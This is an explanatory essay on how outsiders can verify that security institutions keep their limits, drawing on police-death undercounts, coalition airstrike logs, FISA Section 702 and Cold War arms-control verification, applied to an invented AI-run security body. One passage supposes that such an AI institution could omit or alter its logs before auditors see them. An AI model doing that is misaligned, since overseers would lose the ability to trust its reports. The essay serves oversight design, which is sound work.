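# How outsiders can check that a security institution keeps its limits when it controls the information

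## Why the institution's own reports are not enough

A security institution, such as an army, police force, border guard or intelligence service, uses force or gathers secrets on behalf of a public. The public usually sets limits on these powers and then has to find out whether the institution keeps them. But the institution holds most of the evidence. Its staff know where its units are, write the reports on what the units did, and can often classify those reports as secret. Rival states faced the same problem when they signed arms-control treaties, and they developed ways to check one another without relying on the other side's word. Domestic courts, legislatures and auditors face it whenever they supervise soldiers, police officers or spies.

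Some writers expect the problem to become harder if security institutions come to be run largely by AI. Software would analyze the intelligence, decide where units go and direct the drones and cameras, while humans would set the mandate and receive the reports. No such institution exists, but governments already use AI models for parts of this work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic's model Claude played a part in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in targeting during the fighting with Iran.

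### Why fixed limits

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, has described two routes towards such a body. *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the more remote one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Whoever builds it first decides what it obeys. If AI then improves very quickly, the project behind it might gain a lead so large that it could rapidly raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. The project would then be a world government in practice, regardless of its charter. Forethought calls the argument speculative and unfinished, and accepts that bottlenecks might prevent anything so dramatic.

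A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), drafts a treaty to prevent any one country from taking over such a project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Leaders of every founding member could use kill switches in the data centres, and each member would hold one encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. These are strong powers, but governments need to be able to tell when to use a kill switch for it to be useful.

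The more immediate risk is in ordinary ministries. Forethought notes in its policy piece that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or delay carrying them out, as several South Korean commanders did in the 2024 constitutional crisis. Replacing these people with AI may remove that check. The proposals include full logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to oversight bodies, software that confines weapons to set areas, and a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command.

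The last two are close to what writers on this subject sometimes call a bright-line limit, a rule whose breach can be established as a fact without judging motives or proportion. To check a rule that force must be "proportionate", a person has to follow the reasoning behind each use of force. If that reasoning draws on more data than any human can read, or if the system can produce a persuasive case for every exception, the person has little choice but to accept the conclusion. To check a rule against armed units in a certain valley, a person only has to find out whether any are there, however good the argument for sending them. The drawback is that a fixed limit will sometimes forbid an action that would have been right.

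But Forethought also argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning as they work and leave records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. This advantage depends on the records being complete and reaching the auditors unaltered, and on the written reasoning being what actually drove the decision. An institution that keeps its own logs could omit records or alter them before the auditors see them.

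### An invented institution

The following institution is invented. It is a security body run largely by AI, it has told the world that it operates 40 sites, and its founders have bound it to five limits:

- (A) no armed units inside a named territory;
- (B) no more than 500 armed drones;
- (C) no facility outside the declared list of 40;
- (D) no lethal force without prior recorded approval by a named human;
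- (E) no surveillance of political organisations.

The institution's overseers are the humans, and the human-controlled bodies, entitled to check it. Every month it sends them a declaration, its own account of what it has, where those things are and what it did. Suppose the latest declaration lists the 40 sites, with 470 armed drones spread across them.

Monitoring means collecting observations of what the institution does, for example by photographing each site from orbit once a week. Verification means judging from those observations whether the institution has kept a limit, so collecting photographs that nobody examines is monitoring without verification. An analyst verifies limit B by counting the drones in the photographs, allowing for the ones under roofs, and concluding that the total is below 500.

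A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. It is correct if what it states is true, for example if the 30 drones listed for site 12 are at site 12. It is complete if it leaves nothing out, for example if there is no undeclared site 41. Overseers can test correctness by checking each item on the list, but they can't test completeness that way because a hidden site isn't on the list. Limit C is entirely a matter of completeness, as are most of the failures described below.

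### Four kinds of control over information

An institution can control information in several ways, and each can make limit D hard to check for a different reason. If it decides what the strike system records, the software may store the time and the target but have no field for the human who approved the strike, so there will be no record of the approval to check later. If it keeps the records, it can add an approval the morning after. If it decides who may see them, it may give overseers a monthly total and keep the entries themselves secret. If it controls the analysis, overseers who hold every log may still depend on its software to sort a million entries and pick out the doubtful ones.

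Each kind of control over information needs a different remedy. Campaigns for better oversight often seek the right to see an institution's files, but that right helps little when the institution never recorded the fact in question. Two comparisons of official and independent death counts show how often this happens.

### Police killings in the United States

The US National Vital Statistics System compiles the government's mortality statistics from death certificates in every state. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), published in *The Lancet*, compared these statistics with three databases that outsiders had built from news reports and public records requests: Fatal Encounters, Mapping Police Violence, and *The Guardian*'s The Counted. The researchers estimated that police killed 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018, and that the official figures omitted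 17,100 of those deaths, or 55.5 per cent.

The outside databases used for the estimate did not reach back to 1980. Their usable years ran from 2005 to 2019, and The Counted, which the researchers used as their benchmark, covered only 2015 and 2016. The researchers used the years in which the sources overlapped to estimate the share of police killings that the official system records, separately for each state and racial or ethnic group. They then divided the official numbers by that share. Where the system records 45 per cent of deaths, for instance, 100 recorded killings imply about 222 actual ones. Calculating the totals for the 1980s and 1990s therefore meant assuming that death certificates missed police killings at about the same rate then as later, with an adjustment only for the proportion of recorded killings that involved firearms.

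A more direct check exists for a single year. An earlier study, which the *Lancet* paper cites, matched the people listed in The Counted for 2015 to individual official records. It put the true number at 1,166. The government's system had 524 of them and the newspaper had 1,086. That is 45 per cent against 93 per cent, with no projection into the past, and it agrees closely with the longer estimate. (The newspaper missed some deaths too. An independent count is not a complete one merely because it is independent.)

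Deaths caused by police can be misclassified without anyone forging a certificate. The form has an open box for the certifier to describe how the injury occurred, but it doesn't tell them to mention the police. If they don't, the coders who turn the text into statistics will classify the death as something else, usually an ordinary homicide. Sometimes the certificate does mention the police and the coders still misclassify the death. In small rural counties, the coroner may be a physician with no forensic training, a mortician or the sheriff.

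Some deaths may also be misreported because of pressure. Many coroners and medical examiners work for police departments or inside them, and in a 2011 survey of medical examiners, 22 per cent said that an elected official or appointee had pressed them to change the cause or manner of a death. The share of deaths missing from the totals ranged from 16.4 per cent in Maryland to 83.7 per cent in Oklahoma. Coders apply the same published rules everywhere, so the variation probably has much to do with the people who fill in the forms. Overseers cannot tell from the figures whether those people made mistakes out of ignorance or under pressure, but they can tell that the totals are wrong.

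More access to official records would not have solved this problem. The official totals were already public, and many death certificates for people killed by police did not mention the police, so reading every certificate in the country would not have revealed those killings. The outsiders did better because killings also leave evidence in places the police do not control, such as local newspapers.

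### Airstrikes against ISIS

An American-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria in 2014. By the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, about one in 157. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), an investigation for *The New York Times Magazine*, found a rate of one in five.

The two reporters chose three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had held: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 airstrike sites in these areas, interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments, compared satellite images from before and after, and mapped which houses ISIS had used. Investigators cannot always tell from rubble whose aircraft bombed a site, and the Iraqi air force had bombed these places too. So the reporters gave the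 coordinates of all 103 sites to analysts at the coalition's air base in Qatar, who compared them with the coalition's strike log. Thirty sites lay within 50 metres of a logged strike, and six of those 30 strikes had killed at least 21 civilians in total. Widening the margin to 600 metres gave 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed at least 54 civilians in total.

Six out of 30 is a small count. If we treat the 30 as a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 per cent, though even 8 per cent would be about twelve times the admitted figure. A bigger worry is that the two rates may not cover comparable strikes. The reporters studied towns and a city district, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably included many in open country with fewer civilians nearby. But the sample also left out western Mosul, where the toll may have been the worst of the war, and this could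 have made the reporters' rate too low. Their headline ratio of 31 to 1 is good evidence that the gap is very large, but its exact size remains uncertain.

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued in 2017 that its critics could not make the detailed assessments the military makes and often relied on scant information from questionable sources. That is a fair objection to tallies compiled from a distance, but it has less force against reporters who visited the sites and gave the coordinates to the coalition's own analysts. The coalition had made no public response three weeks after the reporters published their findings, according to *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with them by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths.

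Khan and Gopal traced much of the gap to how the coalition kept its records. It did not routinely send investigators to the site, so it judged most strikes from aerial footage, which does not show people inside buildings. When an outsider reported deaths, staff looked for a matching strike in the log and usually dismissed the report if they found none, so a missing entry could both hide a strike and lead staff to reject a report of it. One officer told the reporters that the coalition had "100 percent accountability of where all of our weapons are employed". Yet the log put the nearest strike 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, while the coalition's own uploaded video showed a direct hit on the plant. In another case, the log had a single entry for several strikes within an hour.

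An institution can record civilian deaths, assess them correctly and still give outsiders the wrong number, as the case of Basim Razzo shows. On 20 September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed his house and his brother's in Mosul, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted footage of the strike, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. That October, an internal assessment found the report of civilian deaths credible. The coalition still left the deaths out of the public tally, which a spokesman later attributed to "an administrative oversight". When reporters first asked about the strike, a press officer replied that the log for that day held nothing.

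The New York Times later found the same pattern on a larger scale. Its reporters examined Pentagon documents and visited a sample of sites. They found hundreds of deaths the military had not counted and many allegations that officials had dismissed with little evaluation. At the time, the military's count for Iraq and Syria was 1,417 deaths.

The reporters who did the 2017 survey had evidence from craters, witnesses and satellite images, but they still needed the coalition's log to determine whose bombs had fallen. Overseers of limit D at the invented institution would have the same problem. They might establish from outside that someone had died, but not whether a named human had approved the strike beforehand.

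### The surveillance court

Surveillance leaves outsiders much less evidence than deaths, which leave bodies and witnesses, so supervisors of intelligence agencies depend more on the agencies' own accounts. In June 2013, after disclosures about US phone and internet surveillance, President Obama reassured the public that the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could monitor the government's surveillance. But that August the court's chief judge, Reggie Walton, said in a written statement to *The Washington Post* that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received and could not investigate breaches of its orders, according to ABA Journal's *Surveillance court chief says it must rely on government*. As a result, The Japan Times (2013) noted, when the government reported a violation and called it an honest mistake, the court could not readily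 check that either.

The 2026 dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act involves the same weakness. Section 702 lets the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In doing so, the agency also collects messages to and from Americans, and the rules restrict when officials may search the collection for a particular American. A staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog agency, was favourable. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that supports the programme, reports that the FBI complied with the search rules 98.5 per cent of the time and that its searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025.

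Those figures cover only what the FBI logged as a search. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the programme for another year in a secret opinion. According to The American Prospect (2026), the public learned of the opinion because *The New York Times* reported in April that the judge had objected to certain software tools. These tools let an analyst run a broad search and then narrow the results to messages involving one person, who may be American, which has much the same effect as searching for that person. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical opinion article, agencies had not logged such filtering as a search, so neither the audits nor the annual count included it.

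Unlogged searches can make a reported compliance rate much higher than the true one. If an agency logs 1,000 searches, 985 of them proper, and makes another 500 improper ones through a tool that keeps no log, it will report 98.5 per cent compliance in good faith, but the true rate will be about 66 per cent. The number of unlogged searches the real agencies made is not public.

In the programme's defence, the Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Justice Department decided that using the FBI's filter counts as a search, and that the bureau now records it. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the programme, replies that the court's opinion reportedly concerns a second, similar FBI tool, and others at the NSA and the CIA. Publishing the opinion would do much to settle the matter. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who has read it, told colleagues on 3 June that it describes serious abuses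 and that the administration had refused a request from the Intelligence Committee's leaders to publish it by 15 May. It was still secret at the end of October.

President Trump dismissed members of the watchdog board in January 2025. In May, Walton, the same judge, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the reinstatement of the two members who had sued, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). One of them, Travis LeBlanc, told Just Security that the board needs three members to conduct business and had one left, so it could not issue reports as a board. The government appealed, and the appeal judges put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar dismissal. On 29 June 2026, the Court held that Congress cannot protect the heads of most independent agencies from removal without cause,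 as the privacy group EPIC (2026) reported. That ruling probably weakens the dismissed members' claim, and it means that the president can now dismiss the heads of many American watchdogs that oversee his own agencies without giving a cause.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that senior Democrats wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress sat, while Wyden and others were holding out for reforms such as a warrant requirement. A warrant requirement would tighten the conditions for a search, but would not by itself bring an unlogged search to a judge's attention.

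### Means of checking that do not rest on the institution's word

Overseers can gather their own evidence in four ways. They can watch from outside, using satellites or local news reports, which were used to count police killings. They can send inspectors who have a right to enter, and some intelligence overseers already have direct access to agency computer systems. They can put instruments at the sites and keep control of the data. They can also insist on records that the institution cannot change afterwards and compare them with records from elsewhere; the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026 is an early case of such work on AI. For the invented institution, satellites would help a good deal in checking limit A and somewhat in checking limit B, but finding a hidden site 41 would probably require a tip-off and a visit. Checking limit D depends on the approval log. Limit E is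 the hardest of the five to check, because an institution can read a political party's messages without moving a vehicle or putting up a building.

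## Choosing limits whose breach can be seen from outside

Part of what makes limit E so hard to check is its wording, and founders who wanted similar protection could have written the rule differently. The aim in drafting is a rule whose breach leaves evidence that the institution does not control. Four questions help in judging a draft:

1. Does a breach leave a physical trace?
2. How long does the trace last?
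3. Does permitted activity leave the same trace?
4. Who besides the institution holds evidence of the breach?

Physical traces matter because outsiders know how to test them. Arms-control checks depend on measurements that trained experts can validate independently, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and methods for examining the inside of an AI system have not reached that standard. Some traces also last longer than others. Trucks can cross a valley overnight, while the radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in breach of a 1972 treaty stood for years. Outsiders can also use evidence held outside the institution, as local newspapers made the independent counts of police killings possible.

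A draft can do well on all of this and still fail on the third question. In 1969 American officials were considering a ban on testing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which release several warheads at separate targets. Such a test is easy to notice because several objects separate in space. But American spy satellites dropped their film back to Earth in re-entry capsules, and the next model would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, compared warheads with film capsules by time and place of release, weight, drag and propulsion. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, he reported that none of these differed enough to define a verifiable ban.

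### Why SALT I counted launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced their first agreements in May 1972. Each side feared the other's nuclear warheads, but warheads are small and sit inside missiles, which are themselves inside silos or submarines. So the negotiators limited the launchers, which are the silos and submarine tubes. The *Interim Agreement* (1972, Federation of American Scientists copy) barred both sides from starting to build fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It allowed the United States at most 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union 950, and it did not limit warheads.

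A missile silo does well on the four questions because it is large, takes a long time to build and stays in one place. American CORONA satellites searched wide areas for new sites, and GAMBIT satellites then photographed a few of them in detail. In 1968 intelligence analysts stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new missile complexes in the past year, because they trusted CORONA to have shown any that existed. Overseers of limit C would need this kind of finding about completeness. However, The Space Review also reports that officials at the reconnaissance office worried that the negotiators expected too much of the satellites. Some other structures also looked like missile silos. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists Soviet silos for launch-control facilities among the alleged breaches of the freeze.

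The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to increase the size of missile silos "significantly", and then recorded that this meant by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The agreement also forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition of "heavy". The Americans announced their own definition, which did not bind the Soviet side.

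A similar proposal had failed in 1964, and scholars disagree about what changed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits better satellites, while *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. A 1971 American intelligence estimate discussed these physical differences at length, which supports the second explanation, but satellites were improving over the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

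### Counting rules

Once missiles carried several warheads each, the number of silos was a poor guide to the number of warheads. According to The Aerospace Corporation (2021), the outline for the next treaty, SALT II, allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be systems with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). But a satellite photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are inside.

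The negotiators of the SALT II treaty (1979) based its counting rules on flight tests, which each side could observe. In the Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty, if a side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as a MIRV missile, even one that carried a single warhead. The same rule applied to launchers. All the launchers in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, counted as MIRV launchers regardless of what was in them.

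The treaty exempted a plane of a heavy-bomber type from the count if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev planes as tankers and agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty taking effect.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, assigned a fixed warhead count to each missile type. Each deployed Soviet SS-18 missile counted as ten warheads, so 100 of them used up 1,000 of the 6,000 warheads the treaty allowed, however many they actually carried. New START (2010) counted the warheads on each missile, which required inspections, but it still counted each heavy bomber as one warhead.

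Overseers could use a type rule for limit B, counting every drone of a model that has ever carried a weapon as armed. If the invented institution has 470 armed drones and 200 more of the same model that it uses only for photography, its total becomes 670, which is over the limit. It would have to give some up or make the camera drones visibly unable to carry weapons. The rule will sometimes overcount, but it makes the institution responsible for removing the ambiguity, since the institution knows what each drone carries.

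### What the count leaves out

Such rules limit what people can count as a substitute for what they care about. SALT I froze the number of land-based launchers while the United States was concentrating on MIRVs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). A silo holding a Minuteman III with three warheads counted the same as a silo holding an older missile with one, so either side could triple the warheads in a missile field without breaking the agreement. Either side could also build mobile land-based launchers, since the American delegation had dropped its proposal to ban them in order to get the agreement finished.

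Proposals for limits on AI development have the same weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the amount of computation in a model's main training run as a proxy for danger, used because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to support a better measure. Mark Daley, an AI researcher who has written on arms control, objects that the proxy will not last. He writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that more efficient algorithms could let a developer stay under a computation limit and still build what the limit was meant to prevent, and that a finished model can gain new abilities from extra computation while it is in use.

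Limit B has this problem too. The institution could keep to 500 drones and fit each one with more missiles. A second limit on missiles would help, but missiles are smaller than drones and easier to hide.

### A ban that depended on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature a few weeks before SALT I, does very badly on the third question. It prohibits states from developing or holding germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A state may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, so whether a stock breaches the convention depends on what it is for.

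The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. People do catch anthrax that way, and such an outbreak could have looked much the same from outside, so even dozens of deaths did not settle the question. Western governments got a much clearer picture only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

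The convention still has no standing verification system. Daley observes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and that the plant around it may hold valuable trade secrets. He adds that negotiations on a verification protocol also failed for political reasons, including disputes over export controls and defensive research. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to observe than possession.

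### When observation reveals too much

Inspectors could in principle search every fermenter in a country. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse such searches even when they have no illegal weapons, because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn how to attack. Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep to the deal when

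[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and the watcher could offer all of it as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat gains from having the new weapons rather than suffering the punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

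In an invented example where S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent, τ must be at least 44 per cent. If λ, the effort's chance of success each period, is 15 per cent instead, τ must be at least 76 per cent. Faster arming therefore requires closer observation. But closer observation may also reveal where the defences are weak, and above some level the watcher would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the observation needed to deter cheating is below that level. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some level of inspection would always work.

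Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction for years, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. During the first Cold War talks on banning intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The second round succeeded with narrower inspections and a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

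The third case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the 2003 war. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which guarded him and was responsible for hiding weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

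Iraq is the strongest of the three cases, because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. According to the paper, the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. This figure shows how large the cases are, but not what share of failed arms control the trade-off explains.

Other scholars start from what states want. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts willingness to bargain ahead of any question about verification. Vaynman's later book attributes some agreements to uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader. Coe and Vaynman respond to accounts based on motive by arguing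 that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to spend less to get it, and that a rival's intentions stop mattering when monitoring is good enough.

That answer depends on someone punishing a detected breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, says that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, the formula overstates deterrence. If half of detected breaches go unpunished, a 76 per cent chance of detection means only a 38 per cent chance of punishment.

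Unlike a rival state, the invented institution has founders who can impose inspections on it. But it would also have real enemies, and a leaked list of drone positions would help them. If the institution resisted, overseers would have to allow that the reason might be innocent, and they would need some form of managed access to find out without exposing everything else. Better software for analysing the data won't necessarily help because, as Daley points out, the tools that find a breach in routine data can also find secrets in it.

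### Technologies that look alike

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies this problem affects most. They rate each one on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Opening a widely used technology to inspectors is riskier because they will see many other things along with it. Vaynman and Volpe apply the two ratings to 24 weapons technologies and 29 episodes, some of which ended in agreements and some in failure.

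Nuclear material is hard to classify from outside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are few and isolated, so states could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their forces. Warships are everywhere but look different from merchant ships, so states could rely mostly on their own intelligence. The worst combination is a technology that is in use everywhere and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. One study calls this the "dead zone" and places drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in it. The study found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, and describes it as badly flawed.

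Limits on anti-satellite weapons are hard to check from outside because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have settled the question, but a 1984 American report called the resulting disclosures an unacceptable risk.

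The pattern fits the theory, though only five technologies are in the dead zone and the researchers did the rating themselves. They also accept that politics and the balance of power affect the outcome. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest limiting how states use them instead of what states own, but observers will often detect a breach of such limits only after the damage is done.

### Scoring the five limits

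The table applies the four questions to the invented institution.

| Limit | Trace of a breach | How long it lasts | Does permitted activity look the same? | Who else has evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no armed units in the territory | Vehicles, camps, people | Hours to months | Only if unarmed units may enter | Residents, satellite operators | Visible |
| B: at most 500 armed drones | The drones themselves | Years, but often under a roof | Yes, if unarmed drones share the design | Manufacturers, suppliers | Countable with access |
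| C: no undeclared facility | Buildings, power use, traffic | Years | Yes, a warehouse looks like any other | Builders, power companies, neighbours | Hard, because the site could be anywhere |
| D: no lethal force without prior approval | Bodies and craters, but no trace of the approval | Years for the damage | Yes, an approved strike leaves the same crater | Witnesses, hospitals | Visible event, invisible approval |
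| E: no surveillance of political organisations | Almost none | Often no time at all | Yes, lawful surveillance uses the same equipment | Perhaps telephone companies | Almost uncheckable from outside |

A small change would improve limit A. If the rule excluded all of the institution's units, armed or not, nobody would have to decide from a photograph whether a truck carried weapons, but the institution could no longer send unarmed medical teams. Limit C is harder to fix by rewording, because any version would still depend on completeness.

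### Rewriting limits D and E

Limit D already restricts behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, and half of that behaviour is visible. The missing half is the approval, so the founders could require the institution to put it somewhere else:

*No use of lethal force unless a named human has first lodged an approval, stating the place and a period of no more than six hours, in a registry run by the overseers.*

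Overseers who learn of a strike can check their own registry for a matching approval instead of relying on the institution's log. If no approval was entered before the strike, the institution has broken the limit, even if one is added afterward.

The new wording has several drawbacks. A unit under sudden attack could not lawfully shoot back, and an exception for self-defence would bring back the arguments about motive that fixed limits are supposed to avoid. The registry would hold plans for future strikes, so a leak could warn the targets. Sealed entries that the overseers open only after the strike would reduce that risk. An entry would show only that a person approved a strike, and someone who approves 100 in an hour has probably not thought about any of them. The overseers could at least count approvals against a daily maximum for each approver. Finally, the overseers could check a strike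 against the registry only if someone outside noticed it and someone could tell whose weapon caused it.

For limit E, the behaviour itself is silent, so it is better to restrict the means:

*The institution may intercept communications only through telephone and internet companies, which must each give the overseers a list of the lines they tapped. No line registered to a political organisation may be on the list.*

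A breach now shows up as a match between a company's list and a register of political organisations, neither of which the institution controls. But this protects much less than the original limit did. It does not cover the monitoring of members' private phones, the use of informers, or data that the institution buys. Nor does it cover messages that the institution collects while watching someone else and searches later, which is the problem in the dispute over Section 702. Somebody also has to keep the register, which will leave out new and informal movements. The rule would also protect a registered party that was a front for an armed group.

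The founders could add a physical rule, such as a ban on the institution's cameras, antennas and drones within 300 metres of a registered party office. Party members could check much of that from the street, but the institution could no longer use its cameras to protect the office from attack. If the institution hacked the party leader's private phone from a declared site, it would still violate the original limit E, but overseers who checked only the company lists and the street would find nothing wrong.

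## Watching from outside without permission

The rewritten limit E works only if telephone companies hand over their lists, whereas a satellite operator needs no help from anyone on the ground. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, seismometers, radio receivers and other equipment that a state uses to watch another without entering its territory. A government that objects to being watched can still hide things, jam the instruments or dispute what the pictures show, and the United States and the Soviet Union spent two decades bargaining over all three.

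### From spy satellites to a treaty right

The first successful American photographic satellite flew in August 1960. According to The Space Review, the first satellites used to check a treaty were of a different type, called Vela. The United States used them to watch for breaches of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, where Vela satellites could detect the flash of an explosion.

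When the SALT talks opened in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union had been photographing each other from orbit for years, and neither discussed it in public. American intelligence officials wanted to keep even the satellites' existence secret, but Congress and the public had to know about them to believe that anyone could check a treaty. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system used only to check compliance. A government that had discovered a breach through secret means could then use the open system as a basis for its challenge. The administration did not take up the idea, and the negotiators settled on the euphemism "national technical means," which both sides could sign.

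Overseers of the invented institution would also face Paine's problem. If their best evidence came from a secret satellite, they could convince only people with clearance to see that evidence.

Monitoring from outside also depends on funding. In spring 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, the next wide-area photographic satellite, to save money. It reversed the decision after a CIA official pointed out that the American proposals for SALT assumed HEXAGON would exist. An institution that set its overseers' budget could stop them from watching it by cutting their funding.

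### What Article XII added

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972 to limit weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. Its Article XII has three short paragraphs on observation.

The opening paragraph provides that each side "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal", within international law. This gave spying from orbit a recognised legal purpose. The treaty does not list the permitted instruments, though the reference to international law excludes methods such as flying a spy plane through the other side's airspace. Some American officials disliked this vagueness and planned to put on record that current practices were lawful, but in February 1972 the Soviet delegation warned that it would reply that Article XII needed no interpretation. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance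 Office, speculated that the Soviets might one day use the vagueness to challenge satellites, or listening stations in third countries.

The next provision is the non-interference clause, a promise not to obstruct the other side's means of observation. A right to observe is worth little if the other side is allowed to disable the instruments. The Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970, and French newspapers then reported interference with an American satellite. The reconnaissance office had no sign of interference, but the reports made NATO allies worry that the agreement would lack such a clause. The promise covers only instruments that operate lawfully, and it leaves open whether merely developing an anti-satellite weapon counts as interference.

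The last paragraph bans "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. Without this ban, a state could hide everything under roofs without interfering with any satellite. The ban still allows secrecy about anything the treaty does not limit, and it does not require changes in existing construction, assembly or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always assembled submarines under cover could continue to do so, but a new cover over an open yard would raise suspicions of concealment. An analyst applying the clause therefore needs to know what the earlier practice was. A new institution has no earlier practice, so its founders would have to write down at the start which roofs and hangars they allow.

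The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. The two sides could raise ambiguous situations and accidental interference there, and each supplied the commission with information voluntarily.

### Opening roofs and sharing test data

A state can keep a promise not to hide things and still show very little. Mobile missiles, for example, are normally kept in garages, out of satellites' view. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty addressed this with cooperative displays, in which one side could ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs at certain bases for mobile long-range missiles and bring the missiles outside for satellites to photograph. The host had six hours to comply, which left little time to move anything, and no foreigner had to enter the base.

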